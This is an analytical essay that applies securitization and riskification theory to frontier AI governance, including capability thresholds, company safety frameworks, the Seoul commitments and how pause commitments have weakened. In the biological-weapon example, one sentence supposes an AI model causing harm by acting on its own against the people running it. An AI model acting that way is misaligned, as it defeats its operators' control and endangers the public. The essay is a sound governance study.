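# Riskification and securitization in frontier AI governance

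## Securitization theory and the tools of frontier AI governance

In the study of international relations, securitization and riskification describe two ways that people in authority begin to treat something as dangerous. In securitization, an issue comes to count as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside the ordinary rules. In riskification, it comes to count as a risk that institutions manage permanently and with precaution. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because governments and AI companies now regularly call particular models dangerous, and one cannot predict from the word alone what they will do next. A company can publish the finding, add safeguards and go on selling the model. A government can force the model off the market, as the US Commerce Department did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. Whether a government or company is declaring an emergency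 or managing a risk affects who gets to decide, how long the measures last, how much the public may know and whether anyone still weighs the danger against the model's benefits.

There are roughly three views on the governance of the most capable AI models. The first is that it is already mostly riskified, the second is that governments are securitizing it, and the third is that nobody can distinguish riskification from securitization in practice. The vocabulary of all three comes from a theory that a group of researchers in Copenhagen developed between 1989 and 1998.

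### How an issue becomes a security issue

Securitization theory grew out of a debate over what belonged in security studies as the Cold War ended. Traditionalists wanted to confine the field to military force, while others wanted to add poverty, migration, the environment and human rights. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Ole Wæver argued that the second group had accepted too much of the traditional view. It still assumed that security exists before anyone talks about it and that more security is always better. On those assumptions, the field could keep adding issues until security covered all of politics. Wæver asked instead what turns an issue into a security issue.

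His answer drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had pointed out that saying something can itself be an action. Someone who says "I do" at a wedding is getting married, not describing a marriage. Philosophers call such utterances speech acts. On Wæver's account, a state representative who calls a development a security problem also performs a speech act, because the speaker claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to block that development. The speaker need not use the word "security", as Hansen notes in *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011), so one cannot detect securitization by counting uses of the word in speeches.

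Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde turned this idea into a full theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Scholars call them and their colleagues the Copenhagen School. *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, lays out the sequence the book describes. A securitizing actor tells an audience that an issue threatens the survival of a referent object, and that only extraordinary measures will stop the threat. If the audience agrees, the actor gains permission to take those measures.

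In that sequence, the actor is often a government, but the 1998 book also allows for bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups, so a company could qualify. The referent object is whatever the actor says is in danger, provided it has a recognized claim to survive. It is usually the state, but Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an explainer on the theory, gives other examples from the book's five sectors (military, political, economic, societal and environmental), including a religious community, an industry and a single local species.

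For Wæver, a threat to survival is one that a state must deal with before anything else, because if it fails, it will no longer exist as a sovereign unit and its other questions will no longer matter. Great harm alone does not meet this definition. Claiming that survival is at stake pushes ordinary trade-offs aside, since it makes little sense to ask how much economic growth a state would give up to go on existing.

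Securitization theory does not measure how dangerous something is. Critical Legal Thinking compares road accidents with terrorism. Accidents kill far more people each year, yet most societies accept them as a fact of life, while governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights. A person can therefore believe that advanced AI might kill a great many people and still ask whether anyone has securitized it.

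The audience decides whether the claim succeeds. Until it accepts both the threat and the need for extraordinary measures, the actor has only attempted securitization, which the theory calls a securitizing move. The audience may be the public or a smaller circle of political, military or economic elites. Baele and Thomson list the speaker's legitimacy and a favorable setting among the conditions that help a move succeed. The audience's role is probably the weakest part of the theory. Stritzel (2007) found the theory's central concepts vague and in tension with one another, and later scholars gave the audience a much more active part than the original book had. A claim about a dangerous AI model might have to persuade a legislature, an allied government or the company that built the model, and the 1998 framework gives no general rule for deciding whose acceptance counts.

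An exceptional measure breaks rules that would normally bind whoever takes it. Harsh measures that existing law already provides for are hard to classify, because lawmakers foresaw them. It is also debatable whether anyone must take such a measure for securitization to be complete. In a 2003 definition that Stritzel quotes, Buzan and Wæver required only that the shared sense of threat enable a call for urgent and exceptional measures. An analyst who uses that definition will find more cases of securitization than one who requires a broken rule.

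The Covid-19 pandemic shows how the parts of securitization theory fit together. In March 2020 President Emmanuel Macron declared that France was at war and that his measures were necessary to protect citizens and the cohesion of the nation. Other heads of government spoke similarly. Baele and Thomson read these speeches as securitizing moves in which the leaders were the actors, their citizens the audience, the virus the threat, and the nation and its people the referent objects. Curfews and lockdowns followed, along with direct state involvement in producing medical goods. Acceptance was never complete, as critics demanded more parliamentary scrutiny and more proportionate measures. Sweden faced the same virus but largely avoided the language of war and relied on individual responsibility.

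### Why the theory's authors prefer ordinary politics

The 1998 book places every public issue in one of three conditions. A non-politicized issue is not dealt with by the state or publicly debated. A politicized issue is part of public policy, where people argue over it and weigh it against other goods. A securitized issue has been moved out of ordinary policy, and the normal rules no longer apply to it. Desecuritization moves an issue out of emergency mode and back into normal bargaining. Hansen argues that the term should cover only a return to public debate. If an issue drops out of sight instead, people who are still in danger may lose their means of saying so.

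Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde regarded desecuritization as the best long-range option, a program Wæver summed up as "less security, more politics!" Their preference stems partly from the theory's origins in Cold War Eastern Europe, where ruling parties tied public order to the survival of the system and of themselves. These parties could treat almost any demand for reform as a mortal threat and answer it with force. Reformers made progress by keeping their demands below the level that would provoke this response, or by negotiating to raise that level.

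According to Baele and Thomson, Wæver later gave two more general reasons to be wary of securitization, which are that it has anti-democratic effects and that it tends to feed conflict and escalation. When one state's defensive step looks to its neighbor like preparation for attack, the neighbor arms too. Hansen adds that an actor who wins emergency powers usually also wins the right to keep secrets, so the audience may never learn the facts that would lead it to withdraw its consent. This is a serious problem for the view that securitization grants power only temporarily.

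Another argument concerns whether security methods suit the problem. When people began to speak of "environmental security" in the late 1980s, Wæver objected that the phrase would encourage them to look for an outside enemy and a state-led defense against it. Environmental damage is mostly unintended, and much of it comes from a country's own producers and consumers. He cited Buzan, who thought it more useful to make producers, consumers and tax officials count environmental costs than to give the state emergency powers. Duck of Minerva's *Securitization Forum*, a discussion among scholars of the theory, generalizes this preference, arguing that religion should be treated as religion and the environment as the environment, with methods suited to each.

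Some critics disagree, arguing that the climate crisis is so dire that governments should securitize it, because nothing else will mobilize the resources in time. The political theorist Rita Floyd has proposed criteria for when securitization is morally right. Wæver himself qualified his preference with "other things being equal", so a strong enough case can override it. The critics' argument is strongest where ordinary procedure is too slow for the danger, and people disagree about whether this is true of frontier AI.

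### Threats to humanity

Warnings about AI often describe a threat to all of humanity, which the original securitization theory had little room for. Wæver insisted in 1995 that the concept of security refers to the state, and that "global security" was an unclear term with no tradition of practice behind it. In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) acknowledged that the theory had focused mainly on the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups treat one another as friends or enemies. They introduced the term macrosecuritization for securitization on a scale larger than the state, for example with humanity as the referent object.

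The concept of macrosecuritization lets an analyst ask whether alarms in several countries are separate national claims or parts of a single larger one. Wæver had already pointed out that a society has no formal representative, so anyone can claim to speak for it, and only afterwards can one see how much backing the speaker had. The problem is worse when someone claims to speak for humanity. A scientist or a company executive can announce that AI threatens the species, and many people in many countries may agree, but the powers to seize, ban or close things belong mostly to national governments, which answer to national audiences. A macrosecuritizing move could thus win wide assent without leading to any exceptional measure.

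### Dangers without emergencies

The three conditions do not fit well with technologies that regulators have treated as dangerous for decades, such as nuclear reactors, passenger aircraft and new medicines. Regulators license, inspect and sometimes prohibit these technologies under standing rules, and in most years no one declares an emergency. These issues are neither non-politicized nor securitized in the 1998 sense. They are politicized only loosely, because specialists make most of the decisions and apply a special caution that is not applied to, say, museum budgets.

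One of the two ways securitization theorists have dealt with such cases is to say that an old securitization has become routine. Hansen describes how audiences may accept a claim so many times that it becomes built into institutions, after which nobody needs to repeat it. This explanation works well for a secret service founded in wartime, but badly where no one ever claimed that survival was at stake.

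The other way is to widen the concept. Many researchers now count border fences, linked databases and the creation of specialist agencies as securitization, even without a dramatic speech. This makes the concept less precise, and Baele and Thomson report complaints that it has become a catch-all. They also mention that Andrew Neal, a migration scholar, preferred in 2009 to speak of "risk management" because the older theory did not capture what he was studying.

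In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Olaf Corry (2012) took a third approach, keeping the original, narrow definition of securitization and giving the long-term, precautionary handling of risks a separate name, riskification.

### The tools of frontier AI governance

Much of what companies and governments do about dangerous AI looks, at first sight, like the work of those standing regulators. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier this year may be unremarkable the next. Generality matters as much as capability, because the same model can draft a contract, repair software and answer questions about virology, and its developer cannot list in advance everything that people will do with it.

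Developers and outside testers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things that could lead to severe harm. They might check whether it can break into a well-defended computer network or guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. These evaluations measure what a model can do under test conditions, not how likely anyone is to use that ability or how much damage would result.

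A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stated safeguards or decisions. For instance, a company might commit to guarding a model's files more closely and blocking certain requests once the model can substantially help a novice bomb-maker. A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, based on likelihood and severity, above which somebody judges a risk unacceptable. Testers can look for dangerous abilities directly, but applying a risk threshold requires estimating what will happen in the world, which depends on attackers, defenders and luck as well as what the model can do.

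Thresholds usually appear in a safety framework, a developer's published rules for assessing severe risks from its models and acting on the results. The framework specifies which dangers the company tests for, what it will do when a model crosses a threshold, and often who at the company decides. Some developers also write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case places the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead.

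All of these contribute to the broader activity of risk assessment. The assessor works out how a harm could occur, estimates its likelihood and severity, and compares the result with what the company or government will accept. Companies assess single models, and governments also assess a whole technology or a whole country. The assessor may well conclude that the risk is acceptable, in which case the release goes ahead and the next assessment is due with the next model.

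## How Corry separates risks from threats

Long before frontier AI, security scholars were familiar with repeated assessments of dangers that nobody expects to go away. By 2012, some had concluded that risk was the new security. They believed governments had taken the exceptional measures that securitization allows, made them permanent, and applied them to dangers that were merely possible or fell well short of threatening survival. Corry thought such a change would be momentous and potentially a problem, but complained that securitization theorists had barely dealt with it.

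Corry went back to the speech act. In his view, calling something a threat and calling it a risk are different acts. Each has its own grammar, meaning the elements a speaker must combine for the claim to work. Some later authors call riskification "risk-based securitization", which makes it a form of securitization, although Corry wanted to keep the two concepts separate.

### Causes and conditions

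Corry defines a threat as a direct cause of harm, such as an army about to cross a border. A risk lies in the conditions of possibility for harm, which he also calls constitutive causes. If an arsonist burns down a warehouse, the arsonist is the direct cause. The conditions include the solvents stored under a wooden staircase, the missing sprinklers and the long drive from the nearest fire station. These might have existed for decades without hurting anyone. A detective looks for the arsonist, while a fire inspector can address the conditions without knowing whether there is one. Corry calls the inspector's kind of work "second-order" security politics because it deals with whatever makes dangers possible.

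Engineers usually want a likelihood and a severity for a risk, but Corry's risks need not come with either. Morsut and Engen (2023), in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, contrast thinking about threats with thinking about risks in terms of what people know. People who face a threat can name its source, place it in time and act against it directly. A risk may come from many sources at some uncertain point in the future, and people have nothing to act against directly.

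The appropriate response also differs. A securitizing actor presents the threat as something outside the community that nobody can govern, so the only options are to deter, block or destroy it. Riskification implies "a plan of action to govern the conditions of possibility for harm" (Corry, quoted in Morsut and Engen), and much of that plan applies to the referent object itself. In the doctoral thesis *Climate Risk and Climate Security*, which adapts Corry's comparison, Odeyemi (2021) writes that under riskification the safety of the referent object depends mainly on its own attributes and weaknesses. Such a policy often regulates the people it protects. In the warehouse example, the owner has to move the solvents and pay for the sprinklers.

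Securitization and riskification also differ in how long they last. Governments are supposed to end an emergency when the threat has gone. Conditions of possibility rarely go away completely, so riskification leads to lasting programs that reduce vulnerability and make the referent object easier to govern. Corry calls this long-term societal engineering. Odeyemi's later definition of the term, which Morsut and Engen adopt, covers guiding the public toward particular ways of thinking and acting, so it can include much more than physical precautions such as sprinklers.

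### Three grammars compared

Corry's comparison also includes ordinary politics, which the Copenhagen School calls politicization. He describes each of the three by its grammar, its political imperative (what the speaker says must be done) and its effects (what people accept as legitimate once the claim succeeds).

| | Securitization | Riskification | Politicization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Something threatens the survival of a valued referent object | Certain conditions make harm possible to something that people can govern | The issue is one matter of public policy among others |
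| Political imperative | Defend the referent object against the threat | Govern the conditions and make the referent object more resilient | Decide how much to give up for it |
| Effects | Exceptional measures become legitimate, including secrecy and unconstrained action | Precaution and safety margins become legitimate | Trade-offs against other goods become legitimate |

Riskification and politicization both leave the ordinary rules in place, but riskification allows a safety margin. Engineers build a bridge to carry far more than the heaviest traffic they expect, and few people demand proof that each extra ton of steel will save a life. Similarly, when an issue is riskified, officials may spend more on safety than a strict comparison of costs and benefits would justify, on the ground that their knowledge is poor and a mistake would be serious. When an issue is politicized, the same spending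 has to compete with schools and roads on equal terms.

Precaution can belong to either riskification or securitization, depending on what it is aimed at and whether the rules allow it. Morsut and Engen follow Corry in treating the precautionary principle as a guide to risk politics, while Odeyemi's table lists precaution in security matters under securitization, together with the doctrine of preventive war. A state that bombs a neighbor's laboratory because of what the neighbor might build there is acting early and under uncertainty, but the case belongs with securitization because the state is attacking an outside enemy and breaking a rule that normally binds it.

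### Climate change as the test case

Corry applied his model to climate change and argued that risk politics explained much of what scholars had described as securitization. Their description had some basis, since politicians were calling climate change a threat to peace and the UN Security Council debated it in 2007. But like the environmental damage Wæver wrote about, climate change has no outside enemy, and the danger depends partly on where people build and how well they can cope with floods and failed harvests. Governments that take it seriously mostly adopt emissions targets, building codes and adaptation plans, which they expect to keep for decades.

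*Politics for the day after tomorrow*, also from 2012, supports this reading of the policies but complicates the theory. It examined how people talk about cutting emissions, about adaptation and about the security effects of climate change. The talk is often apocalyptic, yet it rarely leads to exceptional measures and more often advances risk management. But the article also argues that everyday risk management depends on those apocalyptic claims, much as the Christian clergy's care for souls once depended on images of the end of the world. If that is right, alarm about survival can be what makes people accept routine risk management, and an analyst who treats the two separately may miss how they work together. The claim about measures is easy to check against actual policies, but the claim about dependence is harder to test because one would have to know whether people would have accepted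 the routine without the alarm.

Corry held that risk politics has both advantages and dangers. One advantage is that a town can raise its sea wall before a flood without suspending anyone's rights. The dangers come from the same features. Citizens can demand an end to an emergency, but a permanent program never reaches a point at which somebody must justify keeping it. Almost anything can be a condition of possibility for some harm, so there is also no obvious limit to what the program may cover. In *Variations of riskification*, Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024) consider riskification no less worrying than classical securitization. They warn that an image of danger everywhere, every day, may justify wide measures to control populations, while experts make the decisions far from public view.

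### Looking for riskification in practice

A group of Scandinavian and Dutch scholars has done most of the work of making Corry's model usable in research, since a theory of speech acts does not specify what to count. They look at the language officials use, which people and agencies take charge, and the tools they employ. Morsut and Rhinard (2025), in *The collective securitisation of climate change*, list signs of riskification in each area. Officials talk about built-in vulnerabilities that need constant attention and use little dramatic imagery. Technical experts gain influence at the expense of political leaders and the military. The tools are models, guidelines and assessment matrices.

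Barquet and colleagues used this approach in four cities that face flooding and heavy rain: Dordrecht in the Netherlands, Halmstad in Sweden, and Stavanger and Bergen in Norway. They coded 65 planning documents, interviewed 38 people and then discussed the results at a workshop with 11 local and regional participants. They considered whether each city treated climate adaptation as an existential threat, a risk or a normal policy matter like education. Earlier researchers had mostly compared only threats with risks, so they could not identify issues that were handled as normal policy.

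All four cities had riskified adaptation to some degree. They described diffuse dangers to many things at once, calculated probabilities under different climate scenarios, and relied on maps, sensors and warning systems. Local history influenced their approaches. Stavanger, the center of Norway's oil and gas industry, had adopted that industry's view that one can manage risks but never eliminate them. In Bergen, a 2005 landslide that killed three people had made extreme weather a higher priority. One Halmstad document even claimed that risks could be "built away".

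Barquet and colleagues did not find urgency. In Halmstad, elected politicians showed little interest in the subject, and officials and outside consultants did most of the work. The assessments concentrated on buildings and infrastructure and mostly overlooked poverty, illness and disability, which affect how badly a flood hurts people. The researchers conclude that riskification depoliticized climate adaptation in all four cities. They also suspect that it hinders more ambitious changes, since residents come to see protection as some agency's job. The usual worry about securitization is nearly the opposite, that it gives an issue too much political force. The findings also count against the idea that routine risk management always needs an apocalyptic alarm to sustain it, at least at the local level.

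The results are weaker still at national level. *Threatification, riskification, or normal politics?* (Englund and Barquet, 2023) reviewed Swedish adaptation policy from 2005 to 2022. Extreme weather in 2005 moved the discussion toward riskification, and the 2018 national strategy described climate change as a risk that adaptation could control. But practice changed much less than language. The government kept using its existing tools, such as research, advice from expert agencies and risk assessments, and the usual bodies remained in charge. *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2023) compared Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands and likewise found risk-oriented policies that officials presented as "business as usual".

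Riskification can also occur in one part of a policy and not in another. *Dutch national climate change adaptation policy through a securitization lens* reports signs of it in the handling of water, but not of heat stress and drought. The Netherlands has fought floods for centuries, so it already has the engineers, budgets and habits for treating water as a permanent risk. Asking whether a whole field, such as climate policy or AI, is riskified may therefore be too broad a question.

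These studies are limited as evidence because most come from overlapping teams and concern rich, orderly countries planning for floods, where few people would expect emergency politics. They do show that the blurred boundary is often the one between riskification and ordinary politics. Barquet and colleagues think modern governments are eroding this boundary, so they prefer to place normal policy, riskification and classical securitization on a single scale, with riskification somewhere in the middle. Corry had insisted on a difference in kind. The scale makes mixed cases easier to code, but it suggests that riskification is a milder form of securitization. The four cities do not support this, because their officials had never declared an emergency that they could then tone down.

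The pattern differs in fields with human adversaries, such as cybersecurity. The EU's first cybersecurity strategy, from 2013, listed natural disasters and honest mistakes among the causes of computer failures, alongside criminals and hostile states. The introduction to the 2020 strategy mentioned only malicious attacks, and the strategy added plans for deterrence and joint diplomatic responses. It also kept many measures for general resilience, so it added the language of threat without dropping the language of risk. Several member states objected to the EU's growing role in operations, which they regarded as a matter of national security.

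Risk methods can also single out people. Aanonsen and Knudsen, in *Riskification and the production of threat*, compare EINSTEIN, a US government system for detecting intrusions into computer networks, with parts of Prevent, a British counter-terrorism program. They describe a shift from pre-empting threats to governing risk, but note that the calculating and profiling produce "subjects of insecurity". In other words, assessing general conditions can lead to a list of suspects. Corry's distinction is clearest for floods, which involve no hostile actor.

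### What the model leaves open

Securitization theory has a securitizing actor, though scholars argue over who qualifies. Morsut and Engen point out that Corry's model of riskification has no equivalent. They find a partial answer in a 2002 study of the French debate over genetically modified crops, in which Heller identified the relevant actors as those who talk about risk as the right frame for a discussion. Morsut and Engen add that these actors must also have enough power to make precautionary measures legitimate. This helps a little, but it still covers ministers, scientists, insurers and consultants. The gap matters more for AI than for floods, because the company that assesses an AI model is usually the one that sells it.

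It is just as unclear whose acceptance makes riskification succeed. Odeyemi proposes a formal test for the UN climate convention. A committee may agree to treat displacement as a climate risk, but Odeyemi counts the move as successful only once the conference of member states has approved it. Odeyemi's thesis applies this kind of analysis to the convention, the EU and the Security Council between 2001 and 2019, using meeting records and interviews with ten experts. It finds that the same network of officials and specialists made both riskifying and securitizing moves in these bodies. Odeyemi also writes that securitization requires riskification, which is hard to reconcile with Corry's view that the two are distinct. A surprise attack, for example, can immediately become a matter of national survival without anyone having managed it as a risk beforehand.

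*Conceptualising climate‐riskification for analysing climate security* (Odeyemi, 2021) reports that riskification has occurred in the Security Council, the UN body with the strongest emergency powers. The institution in which someone speaks is therefore a poor guide to whether they use the grammar of risk or of threat. The article also answers two common criticisms of Corry's framework. One is that the logics of risk and threat intersect, so nobody can describe climate change purely in terms of risk. The other is that riskifying climate change may do more harm than good.

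Corry's model is also harder to apply between states, because governing the conditions for harm requires authority over them, and a government has no such authority abroad. Morsut and Rhinard show that risk politics can still spread internationally. They analyzed 219 UN and 169 EU documents from 1972 to 2023 and interviewed officials in both organizations. The UN was first to treat climate change as a long-term risk, and the EU later adopted much of its language and many of its analytical models, partly through a shared network of specialists. The EU occasionally brought the language of threat back into the UN. Ideas move easily between organizations because diplomats and national officials often sit in several at once. But the members of these organizations broadly want to cooperate. Where two states are rivals, each may treat its own vulnerabilities as a risk and the other state as a threat,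 and Corry's model does not predict whether the grammar of risk or of threat will prevail.

Finally, people can riskify a danger badly. Riskification theory describes how dangers come to be labelled as risks, whether or not they deserve the label. Morsut and Engen contrast it with risk governance, a practical tradition that treats risks as real and looks for the best ways to measure and handle them. How to decide then depends on the kind of risk. If a risk is simple, with a known cause and little uncertainty, specialists can look for the cheapest remedy. Complex risks, whose causes are hard to untangle, call for a wider range of experts. If knowledge is so poor that the public doubts the experts, the people affected should take part as well. The most demanding risks are ambiguous ones, where people disagree about what the evidence means or which values are at stake, and these call for broad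 public debate, including in parliament. By this standard, the four cities had probably consulted too few people, since they mostly left adaptation to experts and held little public debate about it.

Whether the Covid-19 lockdowns count as securitization or riskification depends on the criteria used. Baele and Thomson treat them as the outcome of a securitizing move. Morsut and Engen use them to illustrate riskification, because governments explained them openly and the public saw them as legitimate under great uncertainty. Openness seems too weak a criterion for riskification here. Lockdowns suspended freedoms that governments normally have to respect, and leaders presented them as temporary. On Corry's terms they look much more like exceptional measures, whereas the later routine monitoring of new variants looks like riskification. Secrecy is not conclusive evidence of securitization either.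 After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, as Barquet and colleagues mention, many of the digital tools and data that the four cities used for flood planning became confidential, although nobody had treated flood planning as an emergency.

### A biological weapon in three grammars

Suppose evaluators find that a new AI model can substantially help people without laboratory training make a dangerous pathogen. People could describe this finding in the grammar of risks or the grammar of threats.

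A minister could announce that the model lets any malicious stranger threaten the nation's survival, and that it has to be offline by tonight. The nation is the referent object, and the threat is the model and whoever might use it. If no law allows the government to shut the model down, the minister says the danger leaves no choice. The test results stay secret because they would show attackers what the model can do. Anyone who mentions the customers who rely on the model for work will sound frivolous.

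A public health official might read the same test results and ask what else would have to go wrong before a novice could hurt anyone. The model would have to answer the novice's questions, a company would have to sell the novice the necessary DNA, and the outbreak would have to spread for a while before doctors noticed. The developer can filter requests and guard the model's files, DNA suppliers can screen their orders, and hospitals can look out for unusual infections. Because the tests are imprecise, the developer sets its capability threshold somewhat below the level at which evaluators would be sure of the danger, as a safety margin. None of these steps requires evidence of an actual plot, and all of them will still be necessary for the next model.

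A member of parliament could treat the matter as ordinary politics and ask about the trade-offs. Filters that stop novices will sometimes stop vaccine researchers too, and the money for screening DNA orders could pay for nurses instead. Some voters may prefer faster medical research even at a slightly higher risk of an attack. That position is respectable in politicized debate and might win.

To identify a speaker's grammar, one has to know the reasons given and the rules in force, because all three speakers might support the same outcome, the model's withdrawal. The minister might do so by emergency decree, the official because the model failed a test that the rules had long required, and the member of parliament because the benefits turned out to be small.

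A biological attack also fits Corry's model less easily than climate change does. It is directly caused by a person who means to kill, but it also depends on conditions that make it possible. Police can hunt for the person while regulators work on the conditions, and both may claim authority over the AI model. If an AI model caused harm by acting on its own, against the wishes of the people running it, the AI model would be the direct cause.

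### Questions for classifying a case

The following questions help classify a statement, rule or order about a dangerous AI model. No single answer is decisive, and the answers may conflict.

1. Does the speaker name a direct cause, such as a particular attacker, state or model, or the conditions that would make harm possible?
2. What is the referent object, and does the speaker claim that its survival is at stake?
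3. Do the measures mainly fend off something outside the referent object, or do they change the referent object so that it is less vulnerable?
4. Does anyone break a rule that would normally bind them, or do the measures follow from standing rules?
5. Are the measures supposed to end, and who can end them?
6. May people still weigh the danger against the benefits, and how large a safety margin do they accept without further argument?
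7. Who made the claim, whose acceptance did it need, and did they accept it?
8. What did people actually do afterwards, and does it match the language they used?

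## Capability thresholds and company safety frameworks as risk management

By Corry's criteria, most of what AI developers do about dangerous capabilities is riskification. They describe circumstances that could lead to harm, write rules about them in advance, put every new model through the same procedure and usually then sell it, all without anyone declaring an emergency. This routine work is the best evidence for the view that frontier AI governance is already mostly riskified. Even the laws that now require safety frameworks largely build on procedures that companies already had.

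Officials who promoted the procedure early on described it as risk management. The UK government's 2023 guide *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended "responsible capability scaling" as a way to prepare for dangers before they occur. A company would assess the risks, specify thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each threshold and be ready to pause if those safeguards were missing. Such a pause would follow from a rule the company had already announced, so it would not be an exceptional measure in the Copenhagen School's sense.

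### From naming a hazard to releasing a model

A safety framework starts by naming hazards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (December 2023, revised April 2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI tracks a capability if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The list describes what a model might make possible for any user and names no hostile states or terrorist groups, which brings it close to Corry's conditions of possibility for harm. Although the harms are enormous, OpenAI can apply the framework without claiming that a nation's survival is at stake.

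Next, the company defines capability thresholds. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one with Critical capability could open routes that did not exist before. In cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

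- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI published its first thresholds when no model was near them. Setting thresholds this early is typical of risk management, and makes it harder for an executive or a minister to claim later that a dangerous model surprised everyone and left no choice.

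Testers then evaluate the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists features that many companies' policies share. These include a timetable for evaluations and an intention to draw out everything a model can do, since a careless test could make a dangerous model look safe. The results are still often unclear, and companies have responded by taking precautions before a danger is confirmed. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with biological and similar weapons. This approach puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is harmless, and it is the kind of safety margin that Corry associates with riskification.

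OpenAI does not release a model at the High capability level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, safeguards must also work during development, even if the company never plans to release it, because thieves could steal the model or it could do damage from inside the company's own network. Common safeguards include training the model to refuse some requests, screening what users ask, limiting who gets access and encrypting the model's files. Most of these are "second-order" in Corry's sense, because they take away something a criminal would need rather than catching the criminal.

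These safeguards never reduce the risk to zero, so someone has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. This only partly fits Morsut and Rhinard's signs of riskification, which include technical experts gaining influence over political leaders. OpenAI's experts advise, but the decisions are made by executives who have a commercial interest in selling the product.

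The last step is deciding whether and how to deploy the model. A company can release it with some abilities blocked, or give the full version only to customers it has vetted. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which borrows from aviation and nuclear power, recommends carrying out much of the procedure before the final training run, when doing so is least burdensome. OpenAI has also adopted the kind of documentation used in older industries. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

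### The promise made in Seoul

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments used a summit in Seoul to make this procedure a common expectation. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, agreed to voluntary commitments, and others joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

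According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the framework had to set out the thresholds at which the company would consider a risk "intolerable" unless mitigated, and the steps for staying below them. The companies also agreed to assign enough resources to internal oversight and to be open about how they were carrying out the commitments. Their strictest promise, quoted in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, was to "not develop or deploy" a model "at all" if its risk could not be brought below the threshold.

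Risk managers also set absolute limits, so this can be risk management even though it resembles the grammar of threats in leaving no room to weigh the danger against the benefits. British safety regulators have long sorted the risks of nuclear power into those that are intolerable whatever the benefit, those that an operator may run if it reduces them as far as is reasonably practicable, and those that hardly matter. A reactor in the intolerable group does not operate, and this is not considered an emergency power. Similarly, a company that withholds its own product breaks no rule that normally binds it.

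The promise not to deploy is weaker than it sounds because the companies agreed to set risk thresholds, meaning levels of expected harm, but their frameworks mostly contain capability thresholds. When a model crosses a capability threshold, the company can add safeguards and conclude that the risk never became intolerable. The promise takes effect only if the company decides that its own safeguards have failed, and each company also chooses where its threshold lies. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed on the last day of the summit to develop shared risk thresholds, which would take part of that choice away from the companies.

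### Three companies and the commitment to halt

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all follow roughly the procedure described above, with different names for its parts. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links capability thresholds to "AI Safety Levels", which are packages of safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has "critical capability levels", and the company tries to time its tests so that they give warning before a model reaches one. Under the September 2025 version, once a model reaches such a level, the company prepares a safety case and releases the model only if an internal governance body finds the case adequate. If a model could greatly speed up AI research, the company may also review it before its own staff use it on a large scale.

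The larger differences concern when a company must stop. METR's comparison of the policies as of August 2025 includes commitments to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards for it are ready. Anthropic's original 2023 policy had the clearest version, a promise to pause training more powerful models if their abilities outran its safety procedures. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Version 3 of the policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It replaced the promise with a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports.

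OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already said that their safety commitments could depend on what competitors do. The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the protocols in its safety framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

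These clauses fit poorly with the view that safety frameworks are riskification. Engineers do not make a bridge thinner because the next town has built a thin one. A company that lowers its safety margin to keep up with a rival is trading safety for market position, which is closer to what Corry calls politicization. The companies' best reply is that risk depends on the whole situation. Once anyone can download a model that helps with cyberattacks, withholding a second one with the same ability protects fewer people. But these frameworks exist for the most capable model in the world, and the reply works much less well there than for a model that merely matches what is already available.

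Demands for documentation grew as the commitments to halt became looser. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because AI models behave less predictably than aircraft or reactors.

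Two months later OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and external release, with a review before each move to the next stage. During research the model trains without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Earlier frameworks had focused mainly on release. Stage reviews apply precautions throughout the process and give the company several opportunities to stop a model from advancing.

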